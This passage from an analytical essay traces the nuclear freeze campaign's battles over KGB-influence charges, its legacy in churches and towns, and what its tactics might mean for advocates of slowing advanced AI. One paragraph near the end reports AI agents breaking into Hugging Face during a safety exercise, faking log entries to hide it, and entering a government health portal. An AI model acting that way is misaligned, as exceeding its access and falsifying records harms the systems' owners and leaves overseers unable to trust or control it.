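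O'Malley's most specific evidence concerned the Central Park rally. He testified that the KGB secretly passed money to the American Communist Party, whose members held the main positions in the US Peace Council. Both organizations helped plan the rally, and the party belonged to the coalition that coordinated it. The connection was real, but Kehler pointed out that the rally was not the freeze campaign's own event. FBI spokesman Roger Young wrongly told Human Events that the peace movement and the freeze movement were "relatively interchangeable at this point." Treating them as the same made evidence about a broad coalition look like evidence about the campaign.

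*Who Set Off the Nuclear Freeze?*, a column answering Reagan, argued that Moscow didn't need to manipulate anyone, because his own officials' talk of limited nuclear war had already frightened people into the movement.

### How both sides claimed vindication

On January 8, 1983, Clark sent Reagan two pages of extracts from O'Malley's testimony and told him that it "directly supports your statement." The extracts included O'Malley's refusal to credit communists with the turnout. A talking point that the aide Kenneth deGraffenreid wrote for the president, in the Ronald Reagan Presidential Library's *Soviet "Active Measures" and the Freeze* (1983), said only that the testimony supported what Reagan had said about Soviet "attempts to influence the peace movement." DeGraffenreid called Reagan's original statement "careful and limited." But Reagan had said that agents helped create the movement,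 which was a stronger claim than the one his staff were defending.

The campaign exaggerated too. In his American Archive of Public Broadcasting interview, Kehler says that the FBI and Boland's committee investigated after Reagan made the charge and found not "a shred of evidence" of KGB involvement. The hearings had taken place months before the charge. Kehler was right that they produced no evidence of Soviet control, but O'Malley had described real attempts to influence the wider peace movement.

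A Wall Street Journal editorial of December 20, 1982, argued that Boland was answering an accusation nobody had made. It granted that most supporters were sincere and that the movement would have existed without communists, but complained that freeze leaders were careless about working with communists. This position was more reasonable than Reagan's, but Barron and Reagan had both made the stronger accusation that Boland was answering.

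The editorial also offered evidence that the communists had succeeded. Its writers had seen no banners at the June march opposing the Soviet occupation of Afghanistan, and the FBI had reported that the US Peace Council tried to direct the protest against the United States. But Americans marching in New York had their own reasons to address the US government, which was the only one they could vote out. The lack of banners about Afghanistan would have been better evidence if the marchers had carried such banners at earlier rallies that communists hadn't helped plan.

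The government papers released since then mostly confirm this account. Casey's memo shows that the CIA had told the White House of its doubts about Barron five weeks before Reagan's press conference. Casey had also advised the White House to ask the FBI about the article. Young said in November 1982 that the FBI had given the White House information in early October, but he told The Village Voice the next year that he could not recall any request to verify the article. Both statements could be true if the FBI sent a general report.

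The record is still incomplete. The library withheld 61 classified pages from its three folders on the subject. The papers are also American, so they show what officials in Washington knew or believed, not what the KGB attempted.

### The Senate attack on Peace Links

On September 29, 1982, the Senate approved a resolution for a national Peace Day on October 10, which Peace Links was helping to promote. The resolution had 35 cosponsors, and one senator compared it to apple pie and motherhood. Senator Jeremiah Denton, an Alabama Republican who chaired a subcommittee on security and terrorism, had tried to delay it. His speech is in the Ronald Reagan Presidential Library's *Soviet "Active Measures" and the Freeze* (1982), in the folder for September and October.

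Denton objected to Peace Links' advisory council, whose members came from 14 organizations. He said that two of these, Women Strike for Peace and the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom, had been publicly linked to Soviet fronts. He concluded that Peace Links was open to Soviet exploitation, "however unwittingly," but did not accuse it of taking orders from Moscow. The other organizations included the General Federation of Women's Clubs and the American Association of University Women, and by the same reasoning their presence could have shown that Peace Links was respectable.

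The Women's International League was founded in 1915, two years before the Russian Revolution, so Moscow could not have created it. Soviet agencies could have influenced it later, but Denton needed to show that they had, and that the League had then influenced Peace Links. Instead, he put a large amount of material into the Congressional Record, including Barron's article and some of Rees's work. When The Village Voice asked him about the Rees material a year later, he said someone had handed it to him and he "didn't get to see it."

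The attack failed in the Senate, which passed the resolution by unanimous consent, and Peace Links kept growing for years. But a women's club deciding whether to accept an invitation from Peace Links now had to consider whether a senator would target it next.

### Precautions

The campaign's best defense against the charge was its demand that both sides freeze, since Soviet agents would have had little reason to write a proposal that also stopped Soviet missile production. But critics could still question who attended meetings or belonged to coalitions.

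Reuben McCornack, the freeze campaign's Washington spokesman, said the World Peace Council had no role in it. The Wall Street Journal wanted the movement to expel communists, as American unions and liberals had done decades earlier. The campaign could have refused to share a platform with known front organizations, and Provance's short visit to the US Peace Council suggests that some of its supporters were already careful. A full purge would have been much harder, because Kehler's office could not keep an accurate list of the local groups, let alone investigate their members. A purge would also have let opponents keep naming new people to expel.

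### Did the charge cost the freeze support?

Kehler heard members of city councils and state legislatures repeat the charge, but he saw no effect on the public. He remembered support in polls rising from the low 60s to the high 80s, in percent, while the attacks were at their worst. His top figure looks too high, but Gallup found a large majority for a mutual freeze in May 1983, six months after Reagan's press conference. Wittner adds in *Reagan and Nuclear Disarmament* that the administration adapted its arms control policy to the antinuclear mood. It would have had little reason to do so if the charge had discredited the movement.

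Alpert saw more damage in New Hampshire. In his American Archive of Public Broadcasting interview, he blames the freeze's losses at the 1983 town meetings on opposition including the Reader's Digest attacks.

Both men could be right. A pollster read people a short question about a mutual freeze, while at a town meeting an opponent could read the KGB charge aloud just before the vote. Some votes were very close. In Conway, the freeze lost by 19 votes in 1982, so ten people changing their minds would have reversed the result. A charge that persuaded only a few people in each town could have changed several results without showing up in a national poll.

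Alpert's evidence still doesn't separate the charge's effect from other influences. The Manchester Union Leader, which repeated the charge, also told readers that the Soviets cheated and were ahead, and Kehler thought Soviet superiority became the opposition's main argument. Vermont's votes were also closer that year. The KGB charge probably lost the freeze some votes in New Hampshire, but it is unlikely to explain most of the change.

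The charge's effect on endorsing organizations is harder to measure. The bishops' committee weakened "halt" to "curb" in the spring of 1983 and then reversed itself, but that dispute was about arms policy, not Soviet agents. Counting withdrawn endorsements would miss any board that was nervous about the charge and quietly decided not to vote.

Churches faced a related attack over money. govinfo's *Reader's Digest (magazine)*, an index to the Congressional Record, shows that a member of Congress entered another of the magazine's articles on March 1, 1983. In the title, the magazine asked churchgoers whether they knew where their offerings went and warned that they might be "Supporting Revolution Instead of Religion." This accusation was different from the charge of Soviet control, but it was awkward for bodies like the National Council of Churches, which depended on money from distant congregations.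 A churchgoer who could not judge missile verification could easily decide to give less. The Presbyterian peacemaking offering was easier to defend because each congregation kept a quarter of it and could see how that money was spent.

### Why some organizations were harder to attack

The day after Reagan's press conference, a reporter asked Speakes whether the charge applied to the Catholic bishops, whose second draft had just called for a halt. Speakes said he saw no connection and denied suggesting any subversion. Yet the bishops were recommending much the same policy as the freeze campaign, so if that policy were a sign of Soviet influence, they should have been suspects too.

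The bishops' independence from the campaign protected them from this charge, because critics had no coalition through which to link them to Moscow. Their church was also well known for opposing communism. Town meetings were similarly protected because local voters put the article on the warrant and their neighbors voted on it in public.

In June 1982 Pravda, the Soviet Communist Party's newspaper, listed the American Medical Association (AMA) among the conservative organizations that had joined the antiwar movement. Because of the AMA's reputation, few Americans would have taken this praise as evidence that it was a communist front.

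Peace Links was more exposed to the charge, despite its patriotic language and its senators' wives, because it had published a list of partners that opponents could search for the one easiest to attack. The international physicians' group was even more exposed because half of its founding partnership was Soviet. It could have avoided suspicion by working only with Western doctors, but it would have lost its Soviet audience.

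## What became of the commitments after the campaign

By the time the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, the freeze campaign, which critics had accused of serving Moscow, no longer existed as a separate organization. But the Catholic bishops' letter, the Presbyterians' peacemaking program and Vermont's town meetings all remained.

### Abeyance, institutionalization and decline

In 1989 the sociologist Verta Taylor used the term "abeyance" for the way small organizations of committed people keep a movement alive between waves of protest. She studied the National Woman's Party, which campaigned for women's rights from 1945 into the 1960s, when few Americans were receptive to feminism. The party recruited hardly anyone, but it preserved a network of activists, a set of goals and tactics, and a shared identity that later feminists could use. In *Abeyance*, Taylor and Crossley (2022) call this a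 "holding pattern" that connects one stage of a movement to the next.

In institutionalization, by contrast, the movement's people or ideas become part of ordinary institutions. Meyer and Laschever, in *Social Movements and the Institutionalization of Dissent in America*, list five routes: individuals, ideas, laws, new government offices and formal recognition as nongovernmental organizations. A church can do something similar by setting up a permanent peace office. In decline, a movement loses members, money and attention, and may leave nothing useful behind. A movement can go through all three at once.

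The freeze had itself benefited from groups that kept going through an earlier lull in the peace movement. *American Peace Movement Organizations* (Colwell and Bond 1994) lists four groups as the core of the movement since the First World War: the American Friends Service Committee, the Fellowship of Reconciliation, the War Resisters League and the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom. The first two helped publish Forsberg's Call, and Kehler had been active in the third.

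### The merger and the loss of local groups

Cortright (2024), in *Peace Movements and Policy*, puts the high point for SANE and similar disarmament groups in 1986, two years after Reagan's re-election. The next year SANE and the freeze campaign merged as SANE/Freeze, and William Sloane Coffin left the Riverside Church in New York to become its president. The group renamed itself Peace Action in 1993 and reported about 100,000 members in 2007. That figure can't be compared with the freeze campaign's size, because the campaign never had a complete list even of its local groups.

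Colwell and Bond surveyed peace groups in 1988 and went back to the same ones in 1992. They tried to reach every group with an annual budget of $30,000 or more in a national directory, and a random 5 percent of the rest. Their totals imply that the smaller groups disappeared much faster:

| | Larger groups | Smaller groups |
|---|---|---|
| Answered in 1988 | 272 | 139 |
| Defunct or presumed defunct by 1992 | 39 (14%) | 51 (37%) |
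| Median membership, 1988 | 1,500 | 63 |
| Median membership, 1992 | 1,000 | 45 |
| Median yearly spending, 1988 | $85,000 | $6,250 |
| Median yearly spending, 1992 | $110,700 | $2,800 |

About 22 percent of the groups in the sample had disappeared, but this understates the loss because small groups made up most of the movement. If small and large groups across the whole directory folded at the same rates as those in the sample, about 35 percent of American peace groups disappeared in four years. Even that may be low, since some groups had probably folded before they could answer the first survey.

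Colwell and Bond cite the medians as evidence of a major decline, though spending by the larger groups rose. Inflation accounts for more than half of that increase. The 1992 figure also covers only groups that survived and replied, so the closure of the poorest groups may have raised the median.

Churches have often sheltered movements that were losing secular support, and the survey found that religious groups were still the largest constituency. Of the 174 organizations that said they served a particular constituency, 100 named a religious one and 25 named an occupation. This doesn't prove that religious groups survived better. Among larger groups, the share that were committees of a bigger body, such as a church, doubled from 3 to 6 percent, but far fewer groups answered the question in 1992, so both figures represent about eight committees.

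David Meyer offers two explanations for the decline. In his essay on saving the world, he argues that people stop protesting when the government appears able to manage the problem, even if it hasn't solved it. In an earlier article, *Institutionalizing Dissent* (1993), he argues that American government breaks up protest movements by giving them many places to take part, often without much effect. Both explanations fit the freeze, because by 1985 Reagan was negotiating with Moscow and activists had divided their efforts among votes on particular weapons.

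### Doctors after the Cold War

Physicians for Social Responsibility (PSR) had about 40,000 members in the autumn of 1990, down from a reported peak of 55,000, according to the Los Angeles Times' *No Time to Grow Complacent*. It was still more than three times as large as in early 1982. Its Orange County chapter had shrunk from 250 members to 180, and most people who called the chapter thought it was a doctor referral service.

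PSR responded by taking on other causes. Its Los Angeles chapter helped sponsor a conference on the environment, and members argued that military spending took money from health care and the homeless. Halsted had wanted the group to keep to nuclear war. But the Los Angeles Times presents the new causes as an attempt to reverse the losses, so taking them on probably didn't start the losses.

Doctors kept making the medical case against nuclear weapons even as PSR's membership declined. In August 2023 more than 100 medical journals published a joint editorial calling for the elimination of nuclear weapons. Its co-authors included the editor of the New England Journal of Medicine, whose editorial board had opposed printing PSR's papers in 1962.

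Hodgkin (2025), in *Why and How Should Physicians Mitigate Threats of Nuclear War?*, credits PSR's early work with contributing to President Kennedy's decision to sign the 1963 treaty against above-ground nuclear tests. Hodgkin sits on PSR's board, so the praise is not independent, but the American Medical Association's ethics journal published the article. Publication there does not make the argument AMA policy.

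### Church teaching became stricter

The Catholic bishops had accepted deterrence in 1983 only on certain conditions, which gave them a reason to check later whether the government was meeting those conditions. In June 1988 they approved a review called "Building Peace." The Heritage Foundation's critique reports that they kept their conditional acceptance and still opposed the first use of nuclear weapons, though they now said the question needed more moral study. They also judged that deploying the Strategic Defense Initiative would not meet their moral criteria, but allowed research on it. A draft had called the program "morally deficient." Cardinal O'Connor objected, apparently because the phrase suggested that missile defense was a sin, and Cardinal Bernardin softened it.

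The bishops claimed in this review that their 1983 letter had led to an "unprecedented process" of preaching, education and social action. But few Catholics in the 1989 survey remembered hearing their pastor speak on the subject, so the claim is hard to believe of most parishes.

In 1993, ten years after the letter, the bishops said eliminating nuclear weapons should be a policy goal as well as a moral ideal. Pope Francis went further in November 2017, when he condemned the possession of nuclear weapons along with the threat to use them, and in Hiroshima two years later he called possession immoral. His statements undercut the American letter, which had relied on John Paul II's more lenient judgment. They also left a hard question for Catholics on missile crews, since the 1983 letter had told them only which orders to refuse.

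American bishops have continued to speak about nuclear weapons. In August 2025 the archbishops of Chicago, Washington, Seattle and Santa Fe traveled to Japan for the 80th anniversary of the atomic bombings. The Archdiocese of Santa Fe includes the Los Alamos weapons laboratory.

The United Methodist bishops' *In Defense of Creation* rejected nuclear deterrence in 1986. Its 2009 successor, *God's Renewed Creation*, addressed weapons and violence alongside poverty, disease and environmental damage. Like PSR, the bishops kept addressing nuclear weapons by making them one of several concerns.

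The Presbyterian peacemaking collection also continues, now as the Peace & Global Witness Offering, and each congregation still keeps a quarter of the money for local work. Even a church that had forgotten the freeze would get a reminder about peacemaking every autumn.

### Reusing the town vote and the short resolution

Only about a fifth of Vermont's towns voted on the Iraq War in March 2005, whereas most had considered the freeze in 1982. According to The Nation, three of the towns voting in 2005 voted no and one tied. The war had a clear local connection, because the National Guard had called up residents of 200 of the state's 251 towns to serve in Iraq.

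*In Vermont, war under fire* (MacKay, 2005) describes the Calais meeting, which opened with a moment of silence for a local guardsman killed by a roadside bomb. Residents ended the debate after 20 minutes, partly because it was turning neighbors against one another, and approved the resolution 133 to 31. But Underhill, the town with the most Guard members in Iraq, voted no. A local stake makes it easier to justify putting a question to a town, but it doesn't determine how people vote.

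MacKay traces the habit of holding such votes to 1974, when voters in Thetford called for President Nixon's impeachment. The freeze campaign took up this practice and showed how far it could spread. Town meetings were also becoming a weaker measure of opinion, since turnout in 2005 was only about 20 percent.

PSR, the Union of Concerned Scientists and other groups revived the freeze's methods more directly in 2017 with a campaign called Back from the Brink. It offers a short resolution to city councils, legislatures, congregations and professional groups. Dozens of cities and counties have passed it, including Baltimore and Los Angeles. The resolution asks the United States to:

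- renounce the first use of nuclear weapons
- end the president's sole authority to launch them
- take them off hair-trigger alert
- cancel plans to replace the whole arsenal
- pursue an agreement among nuclear-armed countries to eliminate their weapons.

Only the last of these requires anything from another country, whereas the freeze would have bound both sides throughout. To endorse Back from the Brink, a council member who distrusts Russia or China has to accept four steps that the United States would take alone. That may be one reason it has spread much less widely than the freeze did, but the main reason is probably that fewer Americans now think about nuclear war.

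Doctrines and texts lasted best because they needed almost no upkeep. A church's teaching stands until somebody persuades the church to change it, and anyone can reprint a resolution or a casualty estimate. Offices lasted where they had regular funding. Memberships didn't last, because people had to decide every year whether to pay again, and public attention faded even sooner. The movement was in abeyance as well as decline, since the surviving texts, offices and groups later helped people start new campaigns.

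### Did the movement change nuclear policy?

In December 1987 Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev signed the INF Treaty, which eliminated both countries' medium-range land-based missiles, including those Europeans had marched against. By the early 1990s the two countries had agreed to large cuts in long-range weapons and had stopped nuclear testing. Wittner concludes that the freeze campaign, helped by other disarmament groups, had secured its objectives. But many activists at the time did not feel they had won. Cortright attended a meeting of the German Green Party after the treaty and found its members glum because they had failed to stop NATO's missiles from arriving in 1983. He told them to claim the treaty as their own.

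The best evidence for the movement's influence is the timing of Reagan's change in language. On April 17, 1982, five weeks after Kennedy and Hatfield introduced the freeze resolution, Reagan said that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought." Robert McFarlane, later his national security adviser, told Wittner in 1999 that the White House had seen the movement as a threat to its weapons program in Congress and possibly to Reagan's re-election. McFarlane's admission is valuable because officials seldom credit protesters with influencing them, as Meyer points out. But an administration that fears losing votes may change its language without changing its policy.

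Other historians give more credit to Reagan. Paul Lettow argues that Reagan had wanted to abolish nuclear weapons long before he became president. Beth Fischer dates his change of policy to the months around January 1984 and attributes it largely to his fear of an accidental war, after a NATO exercise had alarmed Moscow. In the fall of 1983, Reagan told his secretary of state that if arms control remained an issue, perhaps he should go to the Soviet leader and propose eliminating all nuclear weapons. Wittner treats this remark as a response to protest, but it also fits Lettow's account, since Reagan could have held the idea for years and then found a political reason to act on it.

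Gorbachev's role is hard to dispute. Cortright concedes that talks stayed largely deadlocked until he took power in March 1985. But Gorbachev had been listening to Western activists. He suspended Soviet nuclear tests that August, and in November an American and European delegation brought him a petition with more than a million signatures calling for a joint moratorium. In 1988 he said that his "new thinking" had absorbed the conclusions of physicians, scientists and antiwar groups. He had reason to flatter people who were pressing Washington to match his concessions, but he did make the concessions. Meyer combines the two explanations, arguing that the movement pushed Reagan back to arms control, which gave Gorbachev an opening.

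Archbishop Joseph Ryan, who led the Catholic archdiocese for the American military, argued in 1988 that there would have been no INF Treaty if the government had followed the bishops' advice to accept a freeze. He had a point, because after a freeze in May 1983 NATO would have had no new missiles to trade for the Soviet ones. Forsberg's plan called for reductions after the halt, but Moscow would have had less reason to agree to them. This is a strong objection to the freeze as a policy, but it doesn't show that the movement had no effect, because protesters can push a government into negotiating without getting the agreement they asked for.

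A history of protest published by Macmillan argues that the freeze was too well behaved, and that without a militant wing, leaders could easily co-opt it and had little reason to make larger concessions. Yet the moderate groups won some concrete limits in Congress. By 1985 they had helped cut the planned number of MX missiles from 200 to 50. In late 1983 several members of Congress had also made their votes for the MX conditional on a more flexible American position in arms talks. Disarmament groups disliked the exchange, but it moved the White House. In 1992 Hatfield, whose 1979 amendment had given Kehler his idea, was one of the sponsors of the law that suspended American nuclear tests.

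Endorsements by churches, towns and professional groups probably affected policy mainly through Congress. Meyer notes that state and local officials have no direct control over nuclear weapons. They could, however, show members of Congress that the freeze had respectable support at home, and by mid-1982 the campaign was active in three-quarters of congressional districts. Cortright thinks religious support in particular made the movement look legitimate. The Vermont towns voted six weeks before Reagan's April 1982 address, so they could have contributed to his change of tone. The bishops adopted their letter a year after the address, too late to influence that change but in time to add to the pressure over the MX missile in 1983.

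The clearest case of an institution affecting a particular decision came from a church outside the freeze coalition. President Carter had planned to move 200 MX missiles around a huge area of Utah and Nevada. In May 1981 the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints, based in Salt Lake City, came out against the plan and the arms race. Reagan dropped the plan that October. Ranchers, environmentalists and Native American communities had also opposed it, and Reagan may have been glad to abandon a scheme he had inherited. But he could not easily dismiss a conservative church with so many members in the area, and he could cancel the plan without Soviet agreement.

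## Churches and local governments as hosts for AI restraint

Organizers in the early 1980s could explain the freeze in one sentence, so churches and towns knew what they were voting for. People who want AI restraint, meaning deliberately slowing, pausing or limiting development of the most capable AI systems, have not agreed on a single demand. Two public appeals come closest, but an organizer would have some trouble with either at a town meeting.

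### Two appeals compared with the freeze

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published the first appeal, the *Statement on Superintelligence*, in October 2025. Its signers call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence," meaning AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. They would lift the ban only once scientists broadly agreed that developers could build superintelligence safely and control it, and the public strongly supported building it. Early signers included the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, the Duke and Duchess of Sussex, and Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The statement has more than 71,000 signatures, including 5,000 from a matching petition by the group Ekō.

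Employees of the leading AI companies issued the second appeal, "Pacing the Frontier," on July 28, 2026. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development." Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who strongly endorses the request, notes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the signers want to prepare for a possible slowdown and are not asking for one now. Fortune (2026) called their language careful and slightly vague.

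| | Nuclear freeze | Superintelligence statement | "Pacing the Frontier" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplicity | Stop adding nuclear weapons | Don't build superintelligence yet | Develop the means to slow down later |
| Mutuality | Both superpowers, at the same time | Everyone, by implication | An international effort |
| Verifiability | One new missile would reveal a violation | No method given | Left to future work |
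| Stopping point | The arsenals as they stood | Somewhere short of superintelligence | None |

The 2025 statement does best on simplicity, since a supporter could explain it to a neighbor about as easily as Kehler explained the freeze. But it has no clear stopping point. Forsberg wanted both countries to stop where they were, while the statement would stop companies short of superintelligence, and nobody knows how far today's systems are from that. A company could build stronger systems for years and truthfully say it had not crossed the line, and an inspector who waited for a machine to outperform all humans would act too late. A workable ban would need an earlier, measurable limit, perhaps on the computing power used in training. The signers also didn't say who would decide whether scientists agreed.

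The employees paid more attention to mutuality, writing that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares this to a game in which each player gains by pressing on, though both would be better off if both held back. Forsberg designed the freeze for the same kind of problem. Notebookcheck reports that the signers want a slowdown that others can verify, but their one-sentence request doesn't mention verification. A congregation could endorse the request without upsetting many people, but it could then ask little of its members beyond writing to Congress in support of developing ways to slow down.

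### Talks between Washington and Beijing

Any mutual limit would need China's agreement. American officials went to Switzerland in 2024 hoping to discuss runaway AI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). The Chinese delegation treated the danger as almost theoretical and changed the subject to American export controls. Jake Sullivan, then the national security adviser, said Chinese officials naturally see proposals to limit a capability as a trap. In November 2024, the two governments agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons.

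In September 2026, after Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Trump prefers to call all AI "super intelligence", so he uses the term much more broadly than the signers of the 2025 statement did. Beijing's version calls the same talks an AI dialogue (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). Both governments also agreed on a channel for warning each other about incidents.

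The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the next day that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). As he described it, this goes further than the 2024 agreement, which covered only nuclear weapons. But it restricts how armed forces use AI, not how fast companies develop new systems. In remarks quoted in *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent had also said he expected the two countries to share good practice on testing models before release.

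Both governments are still competing. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department restricted remote access to some advanced chips (Global Times, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026). The day after the meeting, Trump said, "Whoever wins SI wins" (Global Times, *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties*, 2026). Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks September's limited results may be close to the most the relationship can support (VOA, *US, China plan AI incident channel*).

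The talks help advocates of restraint answer the claim that Beijing will never discuss it. They could also give cautious politicians an alternative to restraint. In August 1982, House members who were uneasy about the freeze voted to support Reagan's arms talks instead. A senator today could similarly praise the talks with Beijing while opposing any limit. Trump and Xi are expected to meet next at the Group of 20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

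### What religious bodies have said

In 1983 Vatican officials worried that the American bishops were going too far into policy. On AI, the pope has gone further than the American bishops. In May 2026 Leo XIV published his first encyclical (a teaching letter to the whole church), *Magnifica Humanitas*. It called for robust regulation of AI and a slowdown, according to *Contradicting Trump, Pope Leo says artificial intelligence safety concerns not 'fake news'*, an Associated Press report in La Nación. In September, when reporters asked what the United States and China should do about catastrophic risks, he said, "We can't just sit back and pretend nothing is going to happen." He added that he was not in panic mode and slept at night.

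The Vatican's department for human development also published a kit to help Catholics study the encyclical, and the Sisters of Mercy's *Pope Leo's 'Magnifica humanitas'* directs readers to it. The American bishops gave their parishes nothing like this in 1983. But the kit is only useful in parishes where the pastor chooses to use it.

In June 2025, the chairmen of several committees of the United States Conference of Catholic Bishops (USCCB) asked Congress for a regulatory framework based on ethical principles in the USCCB's *Joint Letter on Artificial Intelligence Principles and Priorities* (2025). In a passage quoted by The Tablet, they called AI a tool that could help people overcome many obstacles if sound moral principles guided it. The USCCB has since issued ten steps for keeping AI in humanity's service, including protecting children, promoting the dignity of work, defending privacy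 and keeping human beings responsible for decisions. Most of the steps concern how people use AI, not how quickly companies develop it. One step, building international cooperation, could lead to a mutual limit, but its heading doesn't commit the bishops to one.

Archbishop Paul Coakley, the conference's president, welcomed the encyclical "with gratitude and praise" in USCCB's *Archbishop Coakley Welcomes Pope Leo XIV's Encyclical, Magnifica Humanitas*. His welcome makes it awkward for the bishops to oppose a slowdown, but it doesn't commit them to lobby for the encyclical's recommendations. A letter from committee chairmen also carries less weight than the 1983 pastoral letter, which the whole conference debated and adopted. At the regional level, the bishops of Maryland, Delaware and Washington issued a pastoral letter, "The Face of Christ in a Digital Age," urging Christians to discern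 how to live the Gospel as AI spreads, according to Catholic News Agency's *Bishops warn artificial intelligence 'can never replicate the soul'*.

Southern Baptists were early to vote on AI. Their annual convention passed a resolution in June 2023 asking government and industry leaders to develop and regulate it with great care. Evangelical pastors Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez went further in a May 2025 letter to Trump, which supported AI tools that would cure diseases but opposed autonomous, smarter-than-human machines that nobody knows how to control. Their position is close to that of the superintelligence statement, but they could speak only for themselves.

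The World Council of Churches, whose members include the large American mainline denominations, asked governments in 2023 to regulate AI. That January, Jewish and Muslim leaders signed the Rome Call for AI Ethics, which the Vatican had launched with Microsoft and IBM to promote principles such as transparency and impartiality. Leaders of other faiths signed it in Hiroshima in 2024. A company could follow all of these principles without slowing its development of more capable systems.

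| Body | Main request | Level of support for slowing AI |
|---|---|---|
| Pope Leo and the Holy See | Regulation and a slowdown | Endorse, with a study program |
| US Catholic bishops | Regulation, with attention to children, work and privacy | None yet, though they teach on AI |
| Southern Baptist Convention | Careful development and regulation | None |
| Moore and Rodriguez | No uncontrollable smarter-than-human machines | Endorse, as individuals |
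| World Council of Churches | Government regulation | None |
| Jewish and Muslim signers of the Rome Call | Ethical principles for AI systems | None |

The Future of Life Institute also announced that faith leaders had signed its statement. These count as personal endorsements, since a minister's signature doesn't commit the congregation. A count of every religious statement about AI could be impressively large, much like the counts of freeze endorsements, but most of the bodies included would not have asked anyone to slow down.

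### Local governments and data centers

The New York City Council held a hearing on AI in October 2026. A hearing puts testimony on the record and can attract reporters, but it doesn't commit a council to a position. An advisory resolution would go further, to the first level of support, and would cost the city almost nothing.

Local governments have acted more forcefully on data centers, the buildings full of computers that companies use to train and run AI. In August 2025 the city council of St. Charles, Missouri, adopted a one-year moratorium on new data centers, and Tucson's council unanimously rejected a large project. Residents in both places worried about water, and Tucson's also worried about electricity. According to the Associated Press report in La Nación, AI is a major election-year issue in 2026, and people in both parties have raised alarms as companies rushed to build.

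Most of this opposition to data centers should not count as AI restraint, because restraint has to be deliberate and a family that wants to protect its well may have no opinion about superintelligence. The effect on AI development is also uncertain, since many data centers do ordinary computing or run existing models for users. A company that loses one site can also look for another, which was the weakness of Cambridge's rule on chemical weapons research too.

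Trump said in November that his administration would not allow American companies to build data centers overseas, according to Global Times. If he enforces this, a company rejected by one American county would have to find another, and enough refusals could raise costs and delay construction. His policy would also give the federal government a stronger reason to override local limits.

A council that wanted to restrain AI would also face a legal problem. A zoning rule that limits data centers because of water use or noise is fairly safe, but one that officials openly adopted to slow AI could invite the preemption arguments that defeated Oakland. Councils could avoid this by passing an ordinance about local harm and a separate advisory resolution about advanced AI.

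Opponents of data centers are still worth recruiting. They have already formed groups, collected signatures and learned how their councils work, much as the fight over the Seabrook nuclear plant had trained people who later worked for the freeze. Some would lose interest in AI once a developer withdrew, but others might stay, particularly if an organizer asked them to support a resolution without claiming that their earlier campaign had been about superintelligence.

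### Does AI suit churches and towns as well as nuclear arms did?

The conditions that helped churches and towns adopt the freeze apply unevenly to AI:

| Condition | Churches | Local governments |
|---|---|---|
| Low cost to members | Mostly met, except where members work in AI | Met for a resolution, but a data-center ban can cost tax revenue |
| Request acceptable across politics | Partly met | Partly met |
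| Agreement about the harm | Weak for catastrophe, stronger for children and work | Strong for water and power, weak for catastrophe |
| Doctrine, duty or expertise | Strong for Catholics, since the encyclical | Strong for land use |
| Trained people and texts | Growing | Mostly from data-center disputes |
| Urgent political change | Met in 2026 | Met in 2026 |

The biggest difference from the 1980s is that people disagree about the harm AI could do. In Shenzhen, the leaders of the United States, China and Russia reaffirmed that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, nearly the words Reagan used in April 1982. They could do this because nobody disputes what nuclear weapons do, whereas Trump has called the fear of AI going rogue a hoax.

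People have begun to see smaller harms from AI. VOA reports that nearly 700 AI agents built with OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and tried to hide the break-in with false log entries. Australia says an OpenAI agent also got into one of its government's health data portals. These incidents are good evidence that companies can temporarily lose control of their systems. They are weaker evidence that a future system could kill large numbers of people, so a speaker who treats a break-in as another Hiroshima will lose credibility with careful listeners.

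Churches can more easily agree about harm to children, jobs and human dignity, which is probably why they have said so much about these subjects. The danger for advocates of restraint is that a church with a policy on chatbots and children may feel it has dealt with AI. But concern about these harms and support for restraint can also strengthen each other. The pope connected dignity with a slowdown in one document, so a parish that has studied what he wrote about dignity has a reason to read what he wrote about slowing down.

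### Public concern and the choice of messenger

In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, half of Americans were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI, and a tenth were more excited than concerned. Gallup found the same year that 80 percent wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if development slowed. In the Future of Life Institute's own polling, 64 percent agreed with its position on superintelligence and 5 percent supported the status quo. The institute had an interest in a high number, but Gallup's result also suggests broad support for caution.

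These majorities are about as large as the freeze's were. As Kehler found, such support may not lead to action. The polls show only that people would accept a slowdown, not that they would vote on it or give up an evening for it. Asking people to rank AI against prices, health care and immigration, or counting how many attend a second meeting, would better measure how much priority they give it.

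A religious messenger may not change many minds. Researchers compared surveys taken before and after Pope Francis published his 2015 encyclical on the environment. People who had heard of it were not generally more concerned about climate change, and conservative Catholics who knew of it tended to find the pope less credible on the subject. This was not a randomized experiment, so people who noticed the encyclical may already have differed from those who didn't. Still, Catholics who admire Trump now have to choose between his "hoax" claim and the pope's warning, and some will side with Trump.

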